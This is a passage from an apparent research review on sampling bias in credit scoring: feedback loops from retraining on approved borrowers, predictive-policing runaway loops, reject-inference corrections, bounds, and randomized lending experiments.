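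They also prove that a single round of retraining on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the correct one as the available settings allow, even if applicants do not react to the model. In their example, 90% of applicants are one type, 10% are another, and everyone would repay. The model has one adjustable weight, which a lender that knew every outcome would set to zero, accepting everybody. But if the lender starts by accepting only the smaller type, it sees those borrowers repay and raises the weight to its maximum, which rejects the other 90%.

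*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) simulates a lender that repeatedly retrains its model on the applicants it accepted. The model gradually improves as the sample grows, but it still performs worse than one free of sampling bias.

### Why retraining may never reach the best rule

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) examines when a lender can recover from a bad starting policy. In its model, the lender gains 1 − c when a borrower repays, loses c when one defaults, and gets nothing from a rejection. The lender should therefore approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least c.

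Suppose the starting policy rejects everyone in some group of applicants who are worth approving. The lender's measured profit depends only on people in its records, so it doesn't change if a new rule approves or rejects that group. At least one of the rules with the highest measured profit will therefore reject them and earn less in reality (Proposition 1).

Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate the problem using American credit scores and a hypothetical new bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank first lends only to people who score above a cautious cut-off, then fits a model to their repayments and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was practically useless, and collecting more data in the same way would not have fixed it. More lenient cut-offs led to nearly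 optimal rules.

Repeated retraining may not correct a rule that starts out stricter than the best one. If no update ever approves a kind of applicant that the previous rule rejected, the lender cannot reach the best rule. Proposition 2 covers updates that occasionally approve such applicants. The chance that the lender has found the best rule by a given round is at most the sum, over all updates so far, of each update's chance of approving them. Some learning algorithms change their decisions only when they make errors on the training data. If everyone the lender accepts repays, such an algorithm makes no errors and never loosens the rule.

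Many models make predictions about people unlike those in the data, and these predictions sometimes lead the lender to approve people it used to reject. The results therefore show that a lender can get stuck rejecting the same kinds of people, but not that every lender will.

The lender avoids this trap if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. It can then weight each outcome by one over the chance of approval, so a borrower who had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can use records weighted this way to learn a policy that performs arbitrarily close to the best rule (Proposition 4). They assume that approval does not depend on private information. The chances need not be equal. One of their policies approves everyone above the threshold and approves applicants below it at random, with lower chances for lower scores.

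They tested such policies on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone and the outcome was rearrest within two years. The fixed-threshold rule did slightly better at first. The policies with lotteries soon overtook it, and after about 100 of the 200 rounds they had also done better in total, even counting the losses from their early experiments. They also produced smaller gaps in release rates between white people and others. But the researchers had to treat the county's records as complete and accurate, although earlier decisions had probably shaped them.

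### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

In policing, a loop of this kind can magnify a small difference until one neighbourhood gets all the police attention. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour.

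If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its probability distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. The police never learn that the rates are equal, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split of patrols is equally likely.

If the rates differ even slightly, all the patrols eventually go to one place. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 11% of visits to the east side and 10% of visits to the west side. The east should get 52.4% of the patrols, which is 11/21. If e and w are the numbers of balls for each side, the chance that the next new ball is for the east is

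11e / (11e + 10w).

When the urn is evenly split, the east gets 52.4% of new balls on average. Once the east has 52.4% of the balls in the urn, it gets 54.8% of new ones, and this figure keeps rising because the east's higher crime rate is counted again each time. Ensign and colleagues prove that the east's share of the urn approaches 100%.

They also applied the model to estimated drug use in Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although their estimated daily drug crimes were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36. In proportion to these estimates, the first area should get 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

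Residents' crime reports do not depend on where officers go, so they weaken the loop. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove it entirely, but their formula suggests that they help a great deal. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the first Oakland area gets about 66% of patrols instead of 100%. In the example with rates of 11% and 10%, the east gets 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

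The police in this model count crimes without dividing by the number of patrols. A lender usually divides repayments by loans, so making more loans to a group does not by itself raise that group's score. The lender's errors are more likely to stay the same than to grow with each round. The exception is a lender that counts rejected applicants as defaulters, because each rejection then lowers the score of similar applicants and can lead to more rejections in the next round.

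### Measuring fairness over many rounds

Checking fairness figures every round may not reveal these problems if the lender looks only at people it accepted. As the previous section noted, the measured gap in true positive rates is then always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gaps in base rates and in the share of correct decisions can also be zero among accepted people when there is a real gap overall. For example, groups A and C both had an observed repayment rate of 70% when their bars were 0.4 and 0.6, but their true base rates were 50% and 40%.

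The lender can instead use a second model to fill in, or impute, the missing outcomes. The resulting fairness figures then contain that model's mistakes. Let r be the share of a group's applicants whom the lender rejects, and let ε be the average prediction error for those people, meaning the predicted repayment rate minus the true one. The measured base rate is the true rate plus rε, so

measured gap = true gap + (r_A ε_A − r_B ε_B).

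In the running example, the lender originally rejected 40% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B. Suppose the second model underestimates the repayment rate of these rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy share of rejected applicants, true and predicted | 20% and 10% | 35% and 25% |
| Rejection rate × error | −4 points | −7 points |
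| Base rate, true and measured | 50% and 46% | 50% and 43% |
| True positive rate of the original policy, true and measured | 84% and 91% | 51% and 59% |

The model is equally wrong about both groups, but B now seems less creditworthy because the lender has to guess more of its outcomes. The true positive rates are too high because the model misses some of the creditworthy people the lender rejected.

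Unequal prediction errors can hide discrimination completely. If the model underestimated the repayment rate by 5 points for A's rejected applicants and by 30 for B's, the lender would measure a true positive rate of about 88% in both groups, even though the real rates differ by 33 points. An algorithm trained to minimise the measured gap could therefore reduce it through prediction errors, without treating anyone more fairly.

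*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes an algorithm that limits both the measured gap and an estimate of the distortion. The algorithm also encourages the lender to approve some people about whom it would otherwise have little data. The researchers compared it with an algorithm that only maximised the decision-maker's reward and with a fairness algorithm that was given everyone's true outcome.

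| Simulated setting and measure of the real gap | Reward only | New algorithm | All outcomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, true positive rates | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Bail, share of correct decisions | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| School admission, base rates | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The improvement in lending was large, but it left the simulated lender with less money. The lender's funds started at 1,000 and averaged 1,246 with the new algorithm, compared with 1,625 with the algorithm that only maximised reward. In school admission, none of the algorithms reached the target gap of 0.05.

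All three settings are semi-synthetic. The researchers took the starting populations from real data but made up the rules for how people change, such as the one-step changes in credit score described earlier. The results show that the algorithm can work under those rules, but they give little evidence of how large the gaps would be at a real lender.

### What would dampen the loop

Other lenders' records could serve the same purpose as residents' reports in policing. A bank that rejects a mortgage applicant may still see whether that person repays a car loan. Blattner and Nelson found that defaults on such loans were highly correlated with mortgage defaults among people who had both. These records help only if another lender lends to the people the bank rejects. If every lender uses a similar model, the same applicants may have no repayment records anywhere.

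Changes in the applicant pool can help too. Someone whose score improves through other borrowing may meet the approval threshold and enter the lender's data. A lender that needs to make a certain number of loans may also have to approve lower scorers when fewer people apply. In the running example, such a lender could not keep raising its thresholds every round.

Other kinds of feedback can worsen the problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes feedback through training data from feedback that changes the applicants themselves, such as when past loans affect their credit scores. A high predicted risk can also lead to a higher interest rate, which may make default more likely and so appear to confirm the prediction.

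### Evidence from real lending

There is little direct evidence of these loops in real lending. The studies above rely on proofs and simulations, and none follows an actual lender's model through repeated retraining on its own approvals.

The closest evidence concerns house prices. In 1993, Lang and Nakamura proposed that when a neighbourhood has few home sales, appraisers can't value its houses reliably, so lenders reject more mortgages there, which leads to even fewer sales and less information. *Information Externalities and Residential Mortgage Lending in the Hardest Hit Housing Market* (Ding, 2014) tested part of this theory on 66,238 mortgage applications in the Detroit area from 2010 and 2011. The odds of denial were 32% higher in neighbourhoods that had five or fewer home-purchase mortgages in the previous year. More than 30% of the area's neighbourhoods had that few, including nearly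 all of those in the city itself.

Ding's result fits the idea that past rejections can cause new ones, but the missing information is about house values rather than repayment. Neighbourhoods with few mortgages may also have been riskier in ways the data did not capture. Ding did not test whether low lending sustains itself in the long run, the part of the theory most similar to the loop in credit scoring.

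## Correcting the bias with the data a lender already has

A lender that suspects its repayment records are biased usually still has the application files of the people it rejected. Those files contain no repayment outcomes, so any correction has to make an assumption about how the rejected applicants would have repaid. Reweighting and most forms of reject inference assume that outcomes are missing at random. Sample-selection models and bounds allow for private information, but they need other assumptions or give less precise answers.

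### Reweighting approved applicants

Weighting borrowers by how unlikely their approval was, as Kilbertus and colleagues do, can also correct measures of fairness. Kallus and Zhou use such weights to estimate how a rule would perform in the target population. They give each past borrower the weight

w(x, a) = P(T = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = a).

When the target population is all applicants, this is one over the chance of approval. Proposition 6 states that if outcomes are missing at random, and the new rule uses only the recorded features and group, then a group's true positive rate is

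(total weight of creditworthy borrowers whom the rule approves) / (total weight of all creditworthy borrowers).

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply with a score of 0.9, and another 500 of each with a score of 0.5. In the past, the lender approved half of the men by lottery. It approved every woman who scored 0.9 and, by lottery, a fifth of the women who scored 0.5. Its new rule approves everyone at 0.9 and nobody at 0.5.

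| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy borrowers on record at 0.9 and 0.5 | 225 and 125 | 450 and 50 |
| Weight at 0.9 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 5 |
| True positive rate without weights | 64% | 90% |
| True positive rate with weights | 64% | 64% |

Without weights, the rule seems to favour women, so a lender adjusting for equal opportunity would start turning some of them away. Weighting corrects both rates. Multiplying all of one group's weights by the same number doesn't change either rate, so the lender only needs to know how approval varied within each group.

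Kallus and Zhou tested reweighting in the simulated loan market described earlier, where every applicant had some chance of approval. They found that it lowered the worse-off group's threshold at every setting, as knowing everyone's outcome would have done.

Reweighting doesn't work when overlap fails. In the running example, the lender approved everyone above their group's bar and nobody below it, so every borrower on record had a 100% chance of approval and gets a weight of 1. After the fairness adjustment, the weighted true positive rates are therefore the same as the unweighted ones, 80% for both groups, although the real rates are 67% and 41%. The lender has no loans to members of group B with scores below 0.7, so no weighting can make up for their absence from the data.

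Overlap can also be too thin to be useful. When a few borrowers have very large weights, the estimate depends heavily on whether those few happened to repay. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the lender's 600 loans to women have an effective sample size of 333. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found a much larger drop in effective sample size at a German bank that approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones. One borrower got a weight of 307, and the 4,000 loans had an effective sample size of 342. Dropping new customers from the analysis would largely fix this, but they are the people whose missing outcomes matter most.

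The weights can also reflect differences in record-keeping. Mansouri notes that in the LendingClub data, a rejected application shows the full amount requested, while an approved one may show less because the company's credit department reduced it. A model of approval could fit this difference as if it were part of the company's policy.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Credit scorers have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In the simplest version, extrapolation, the analyst fits a model to approved applicants, uses it to predict repayment for the rejected ones, and treats the predictions as if they were observed outcomes.

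A model can make a prediction for anyone, so extrapolation gives answers where reweighting cannot. The accuracy of those answers depends on the model's shape. In the earlier example where the chance of repayment rose quickly and then levelled off, a straight line fitted to each group's loans predicts that 58% of A's rejected applicants and 82% of B's would have repaid, but the correct figures are 35% and 54%. Adding the predictions to the real outcomes gives base rates of 76% for A and 86.5% for B, although the true rate is 67% for both.

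Extrapolation can also make past decisions seem better supported than they are. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses, trained only on approved applicants. The model rated 256 of 264 rejected businesses as high risk and none as low risk, and the researchers concluded that the rejections reflected genuine risk. The ratings show that the rejected businesses resembled borrowers who had defaulted. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the ratings cannot identify rejections that both the lender and the model got wrong.

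Lenders have used several cruder methods. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, set out the main ones:

- **Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter.** This is the label that Rambachan and Roth proved always passes on the old bias.
- **Hard cut-off.** The analyst scores the rejected applicants with a model of approved ones, then labels everyone above a chosen score as a repayer and everyone below it as a defaulter.
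- **Fuzzy augmentation.** Each rejected applicant enters the data twice, once as a repayer and once as a defaulter. In the version Ribeiro and Raimundo describe, the repayer's copy is weighted by the person's estimated chance of approval, so any group that the old policy approved less often also looks less likely to repay.
- **Parcelling.** The analyst sorts everyone into score bands and finds the default rate among approved applicants in each band. After multiplying that rate by a factor to allow for rejected applicants being riskier, the analyst labels rejected applicants at random in the resulting proportions. If 20% of a band's borrowers defaulted and the factor is 1.5, for example, 30% of its rejected applicants become defaulters.

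A more recent approach, self-learning, labels rejected applicants in stages:

1. Train a model on approved applicants.
2. Use it to score the rejected ones.
3. Label those about whom the model is most confident, and add them to the training data.
4. Retrain the model and repeat.

The model can make wrong predictions with high confidence about people unlike any in its training data, and each round then builds on the earlier mistakes.

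### A test on applicants approved at random

Most studies of reject inference test their models only on approved applicants, which leaves out the rejected applicants the method is meant to account for. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues instead tested models on 1,967 applicants whom Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random for small loans in Spain, including people it would normally have rejected. Among these randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had approved in the usual way. The researchers trained the models on the ordinary approvals, with or without the files of 18,047 rejected applicants.

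Their own version of self-learning adds several safeguards. It first discards the rejected applicants least like the approved ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like the approved ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels some of the rest, and a more powerful model learns the final score from the enlarged data. Using two models makes it less likely that one will reinforce its own errors. Each round also adds more defaulters than repayers, on the assumption that rejected applicants are riskier.

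The table gives the chance that each model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, and the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants it rates safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Ranking measure | Default rate among the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
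| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning with safeguards | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Apart from self-learning, none of these methods did much better than ignoring rejected applicants, and counting them all as defaulters did much worse. In simulations, adding a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants improved the model, but trying to label every rejected applicant introduced enough mistakes to make it worse.

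Correcting how a model is evaluated mattered more than correcting how it is trained. When the researchers tested a model only on approved applicants, their estimate of its ranking measure was typically off by 0.123. Including rejected applicants cut this error to 0.011. The researchers drew a random outcome for each rejected person using the default probability from an existing scorecard, calculated the measure across all applicants, and averaged it over many draws. Under assumed loan terms, correcting the training through self-learning raised the expected return by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent. Using the better evaluation to choose how many people to approve raised it by up to 5.7 cents.

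Monedo made its decisions automatically, so outcomes were probably close to missing at random. The same methods might do worse at a lender whose staff use private information. These results also combine all applicants, and a method can improve overall accuracy without treating groups more equally.

### What reject inference does to gaps between groups

Suppose the lender in the running example has a model whose scores are right for everyone, even below the old bars of 0.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B. This is the best case for reject inference, but the gaps the lender finds still depend on how it turns scores into outcomes.

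| Treatment of rejected applicants | Estimated base rate, A and B | Estimated true positive rate of the old policy, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70% and 85% | 100% and 100% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 42% and 25.5% | 100% and 100% |
| Hard cut-off at 0.5 | 42% and 45.5% | 100% and 56% |
| Parcelling, default rates raised by half | 42% and 36% | 99% and 72% |
| Parcelling, default rates unchanged | 50% and 50% | 84% and 51% |

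Only the last row is correct. The hard cut-off counts everyone the lender rejected from A as a defaulter, because they all scored below 0.4. In B, it counts the 200 rejected applicants who scored between 0.5 and 0.7 as repayers, although only about 120 of them would have repaid. Raising the default rates makes B look less creditworthy than A, even though the groups are identical. The lender rejected more of B, including people with fairly good scores, so a pessimistic assumption about rejected applicants lowers B's estimate more.

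Some pessimism is justified if loan officers used private information, but the right amount can differ by group. In the earlier interview example, where everyone had the same file, 30% of A's approved applicants and 20% of B's defaulted. Among the people the officer rejected, 60% of A and 50% of B would have defaulted. The correct factor for parcelling is therefore 2 for A and 2.5 for B. Using 2 for both would give A the correct score of 0.60 but B a score of 0.67, so part of the bias reversal would remain. The lender cannot determine either factor from its own data.

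Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Reject Inference*, an abstract for a 2025 credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh, points out that if a protected group is overrepresented among rejected applicants, reject inference might amplify the bias. It proposes comparing extrapolation, hard cut-offs, fuzzy augmentation and parcelling on LendingClub data, but gives no results. The comparison would measure what the abstract calls "(inferred)" fairness, so the gaps would include the imputation errors described in the previous section.

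Supporters of reject inference expect it to help disadvantaged groups. Mirpourian (2024) recommends it to lenders as a way to find women they wrongly rejected, in *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference*, a guide from the non-profit Women's World Banking. Mirpourian argues that lenders strongly resist replacing their credit assessments but can add reject inference at the end of the existing process. One of the guide's two methods matches each rejected applicant with approved ones who had a similar estimated chance of approval.

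Matching requires approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, and decisions that don't depend on hidden factors. Mirpourian suggests it for lenders that expect human bias late in the process. It works when a loan officer rejects women at random, but not when the officer also relies on unrecorded interview answers, because the approved matches would then be safer than the rejected women. In the running example, group B's rejected applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.7 have matches only in group A. Using those matches assumes that people with the same file repay equally often in both groups.

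Newer work mostly tries to choose more carefully which rejected applicants to label. Ribeiro and Raimundo label only those who resemble approved applicants and for whom their model makes confident predictions. They found that reject inference generally involves a trade-off between the usual ranking measure and measures designed to account for rejected applicants. Ding and Sykes (2026), in *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference*, propose choosing rejected applicants for whom models give different predictions and limiting how many the lender adds in each round, but they have not yet tested the idea. Bücker cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that reject inference over repeated retraining could raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases a model finds, collapsed.

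Choosing only high-confidence cases could itself affect groups unequally. If a lender had approved hardly anyone from a group, few of the group's rejected applicants would resemble past borrowers, so the method would leave most of them out.

### Two extrapolation methods on Australian loans

Coston and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on group gaps. They studied 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of regions made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded loans. The researchers aimed to predict default while minimizing the difference in average predicted risk between these applicants and everyone else.

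The researchers compared three ways to train a model:

| Training method | Funded applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded loans only | Real outcome | Left out |
| Reject inference by extrapolation | Real outcome | Predicted risk |
| Interpolation and extrapolation | Predicted risk | Predicted risk |

A single default is a noisy sign of someone's risk. The third method replaces real outcomes with predictions, which smooth out that noise and treat all applicants in the same way. For each training method, the researchers then searched models of similar accuracy for the one with the smallest gap.

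The researchers needed every applicant's outcome to judge the results, so they simulated the missing ones. They used a fifth of the applications to estimate how funding and default depended on the recorded features, then drew new funding decisions and outcomes from these estimates. The only outcomes they used to train each model were those of the loans funded in the simulation.

In tests on all applicants, both extrapolation methods ranked risk better than every model trained only on funded loans, and just one of those models had a smaller gap. Extrapolation also produced smaller gaps than a method that combined reweighting with a fairness penalty, though the researchers suspect that the reweighting algorithm had settled on a poor solution.

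When the researchers tested the same models on funded applicants only, the gap looked smaller than it was for every method, and the reweighted models and those trained on funded loans looked more accurate than they were. Banks usually test their models this way, so a bank could have overlooked both the size of the gaps and the advantage of extrapolation.

The simulation made funding and default depend only on recorded features, so outcomes were missing at random. It shows that extrapolation can work under that condition, but not that the bank's data met it.

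### Modelling the approval decision

Reweighting and extrapolation do not remove the error if loan officers used private information. In the interview example, all 100 approved members of B have the same file and therefore the same weight, so their weighted repayment rate is still 80%. One response is to model the officer's decision along with repayment. The economist James Heckman developed this approach in 1979, and Meng and Schmidt adapted it in 1985 to yes-or-no outcomes such as default. William Greene applied it to credit cards in a 1992 report, whose data Kallus and Zhou later reused.

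A sample-selection model has two equations. In Heckman's version, the outcome is a number, such as the profit on a loan:

- The lender approves an applicant if Wγ + u is above zero, where W is the recorded information behind the decision and u is private information.
- The outcome is Xβ + e, where e is everything the recorded features X do not capture.

If u and e are unrelated, outcomes are missing at random. If they are positively related, people whom the lender approved because of a good private signal also tend to do better than their files suggest. Assuming that u and e follow a joint bell curve, the average outcome among approved applicants is

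Xβ + ρσλ,

where ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ is the average private signal among those approved, measured in standard deviations. The analyst estimates λ from the approval rate for applicants with the same file. It is 0.19 if the lender approves 90% of them, 0.80 if it approves half, and 1.75 if it approves 10%. A group that faced a stricter bar therefore gets a larger downward correction, which is what bias reversal calls for.

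To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs a factor that affected approval but was unrelated to repayment, such as being assigned to a lenient loan officer. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption.

These models performed unevenly in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. On Monedo's data, the version for yes-or-no outcomes scored 0.744 on a ranking measure, well below the 0.798 for a model that ignored rejected applicants. A two-step version with a more flexible model of default scored 0.803. In simulations, selection models did better than self-learning only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the automated decisions, and they could do very badly when staff overrode few. They seem best suited to lenders that rely heavily on human judgement.

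### Why a lender's own files rarely contain a shadow variable

Another approach uses a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but is unrelated to approval among people with the same repayment outcome and the same other features. The lender can then compare this variable between approved and rejected applicants to estimate how strongly approval depended on creditworthiness itself.

Bücker co-wrote a 2013 analysis of the German bank's data that used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, which had almost no effect on approval. When he rechecked it in 2026, he found that it had almost no connection with repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a test where 10 is the usual minimum. The original estimate implied that a creditworthy applicant had 939 times the odds of approval of an otherwise identical applicant who would default. Bücker's new range for this figure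 runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not guarantee that ranges calculated this way contain the true value as often as they should.

None of the bank's 13 characteristics met both requirements, and neither did any of the six that Bücker checked in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. He proves that this will happen whenever a lender approves people using the score that best predicts repayment, because the lender will use any characteristic that improves that score, which makes the characteristic related to approval. A usable shadow variable therefore has to be one that was left out of the old score.

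A trait that the law forbids lenders to use, such as sex, qualifies only if past approvals really did ignore it, and an analyst who suspects unequal approval bars has reason to doubt that they did.

### Bounding the possible error

An analyst who cannot measure the effect of private information can instead calculate how much it would change the answer. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general way to do this. For applicants with the same recorded features, let d be the default rate among those approved and r the share rejected, and let δ be the difference between the default rates of rejected and approved applicants. The default rate among all of them is then

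d + rδ.

The lender knows d and r but not δ. Setting δ to zero assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and allowing every possible value usually gives a range too wide to be useful. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst choose limits for δ between these extremes.

Suppose the lender in the interview example is confident that rejected applicants would default one to three times as often as approved applicants with the same file.

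| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among approved applicants | 30% | 20% |
| Share rejected | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Possible default rate among rejected applicants | 30% to 90% | 20% to 60% |
| Possible score | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.80 |

Both ranges contain the correct score, 0.60. B's range is wider because the lender rejected more of B's applicants. The ranges overlap, so the lender can't conclude that B is safer, even though a model trained on its loans would rate B as safer.

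Other data can help set the limits. A bank might know whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans. Suppose 30% did, and that for 90% of the bank's own borrowers, the outcome on other loans matches the outcome on the bank's loan. If the match rate is the same among rejected applicants, between 20% and 40% of them would have defaulted on the bank's loan. Random assignment of applicants to lenient or strict decision-makers can also provide limits.

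The analyst can also calculate how strong private information would have to be to overturn a finding. In the interview example, B's apparent advantage could vanish if rejected applicants defaulted up to 1.75 times as often as approved ones. Rambachan and colleagues call this the "breakdown" level. They calculated a breakdown level for Commonwealth Bank, where a standard analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They also found that changing the assumptions about private information substantially changed which applicants the model classified as low risk, enough to affect who would get a loan.

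Even modest private information can undermine a scorecard. Bücker examined nine characteristics that appeared to predict repayment among the German bank's existing customers. He allowed for the possibility that creditworthy applicants were up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as others with the same file. After also accounting for sampling error, he could be sure of the direction of only one effect, that of a very poor credit-bureau rating.

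Bounds still require some overlap between approved and rejected applicants. If the lender never approved anyone with a certain type of file, it has no default rate to start from, and without further assumptions the true rate for that type could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### The methods side by side

All of these methods use the lender's repayment records and the files of rejected applicants.

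| Method | Further data needed | Key assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | None | Missing at random, with overlap | Changes nothing where the old policy was a strict cut-off; a few huge weights dominate where approvals were rare |
| Matching | None | Missing at random, with overlap | Approved matches are safer than rejected applicants if officers used private information |
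| Extrapolation | None | Missing at random, and the model is right beyond the approved range | Predictions for harshly screened groups depend on the model's shape |
| Parcelling | A factor for the extra risk of rejected applicants | The factor is right for every group | One factor for all groups can create or preserve a gap |
| Self-learning | Usually an existing scorecard, to decide when to stop | Confident labels are mostly correct | Early mistakes spread, and people unlike past borrowers stay out of the data |
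| Sample-selection model | Something that affected approval but not repayment | Private information follows the assumed bell curve | Can do worse than ignoring rejected applicants, especially when decisions are automated |
| Shadow variable | Something that predicts repayment but did not affect approval | Past decisions really ignored it | A lender that predicts repayment well leaves no such variable |
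| Bounds | Defensible limits on how much riskier rejected applicants are | The limits contain the truth | The range may be too wide to guide a decision |

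## Obtaining the missing outcomes through random approvals and lenient decision-makers

Each correction in the previous section needs an assumption about how rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender can replace that assumption with evidence by lending to a few of them, chosen by lottery. Because the choice is random, their repayment rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate for everyone the lender would have rejected. This holds even if loan officers rejected people for reasons they never recorded, because those reasons don't affect who wins the lottery.

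The lottery also restores overlap, which reanalyzing the old loans cannot do. If every applicant the lender would otherwise reject has a 1% chance of a loan, the lender can weight its records as Kilbertus and colleagues propose, counting each lottery borrower as 100 applicants.

### What a 1% lottery costs and reveals

Suppose the lender in the running example receives 50,000 applications a year from each group. It lends $500 at a time, earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $300 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a 60% repayment rate. With its old cutoffs of 0.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B, it would reject 20,000 people from A and 35,000 from B. It now approves 1% of these applicants by lottery.

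| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery loans | 200 | 350 |
| Expected repayment rate on them | 20% | 35% |
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $43,750 |
| Possible base rate without the lottery | 42% to 82% | 25.5% to 95.5% |
| Typical 95% range for the base rate with the lottery | 48% to 52% | 46.5% to 53.5% |
| Typical 95% range for the old policy's true positive rate | 80% to 88% | 48% to 55% |

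The total loss of $83,750 is about 2.5% of the $3.4 million the lender earns on its ordinary loans. In return, the lender learns that the groups have similar base rates and that the old policy approved a much smaller share of B's creditworthy members than of A's. If it then uses the weighted records to set fairness-adjusted thresholds for a true positive rate of 80%, both groups get a threshold of roughly 0.45. On the old records, the same adjustment gave 0.573 for A and 0.769 for B.

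A sample this small gives less precise estimates for particular kinds of applicant. Members of B who score between 0.6 and 0.7 repay 65% of the time, so the lender loses $125,000 a year by rejecting 5,000 of them. But the lottery approves only about 50, and the margin of error on their repayment rate is 13 percentage points, too wide for the lender to tell whether they are worth approving. Training a new model is harder still, because a few borrowers have most of the statistical weight, which reduces the effective sample size of B's 15,350 loans to only about 710.

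Giving applicants just below the cutoff a higher chance of random approval would help. With 350 loans to members of B in that range, the margin of error would fall to five percentage points, and the loans would together earn about $8,750 on average instead of losing money. But the lender would learn nothing about applicants further below the cutoff.

### Lenders that approved rejected applicants at random

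Consumer lenders commonly approve, at random, some applicants they would otherwise reject, according to *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024). They do this to check their scoring models. The experiment with the most detailed public accounts took place in South Africa in 2004, at eight branches of a company that made four-month loans at an annual interest rate of 200%.

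In the experiment described in *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman 2008), loan officers first divided the new applicants they would normally reject into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of being selected, and those with worse scores had a 25% chance. Of those selected, 172 got loans.

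| Loans to new borrowers | Number | Repaid in full | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approvals | 1,405 | 76.4% | $45 |
| Marginal applicants | 172 | 71.5% | $32 |
| Ordinary approvals, low credit score | 295 | 69.2% | $23 |
| Marginal applicants, low credit score | 85 | 75.3% | $31 |

The marginal loans made money even after allowing for staff time. Among people with low credit scores, those the officers had first rejected repaid more often than those they had approved. The difference in profit between these two groups could easily be due to chance, but it gives little reason to think the officers could tell good risks from bad ones among people with low scores.

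The experiment does not show how all rejected applicants would have repaid. Branch staff, whose pay depended partly on repayments, refused 153 of the 325 people the computer selected, so the staff's own judgement affected who entered the records. About 123 of the 325 borrowed and repaid. Depending on what the 153 would have done, the repayment rate for everyone selected could have been from 38% to 85%. The 705 hopeless cases had no chance of a loan. This may partly explain why these loans did so much better than Monedo's random approvals, two thirds of which went bad. Karlan and Zinman also report repayment by credit score but not by race or sex, so it is unclear whether the lender had held some groups to a higher standard.

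Surveyors visited the marginal applicants 6 to 12 months later. Applicants the computer had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had not selected, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. The selected applicants also reported more stress, although that result is less certain. After two years, they were 7 points more likely to have a credit score, and their average score was no lower. A random approval can therefore give someone a credit record that other lenders can use.

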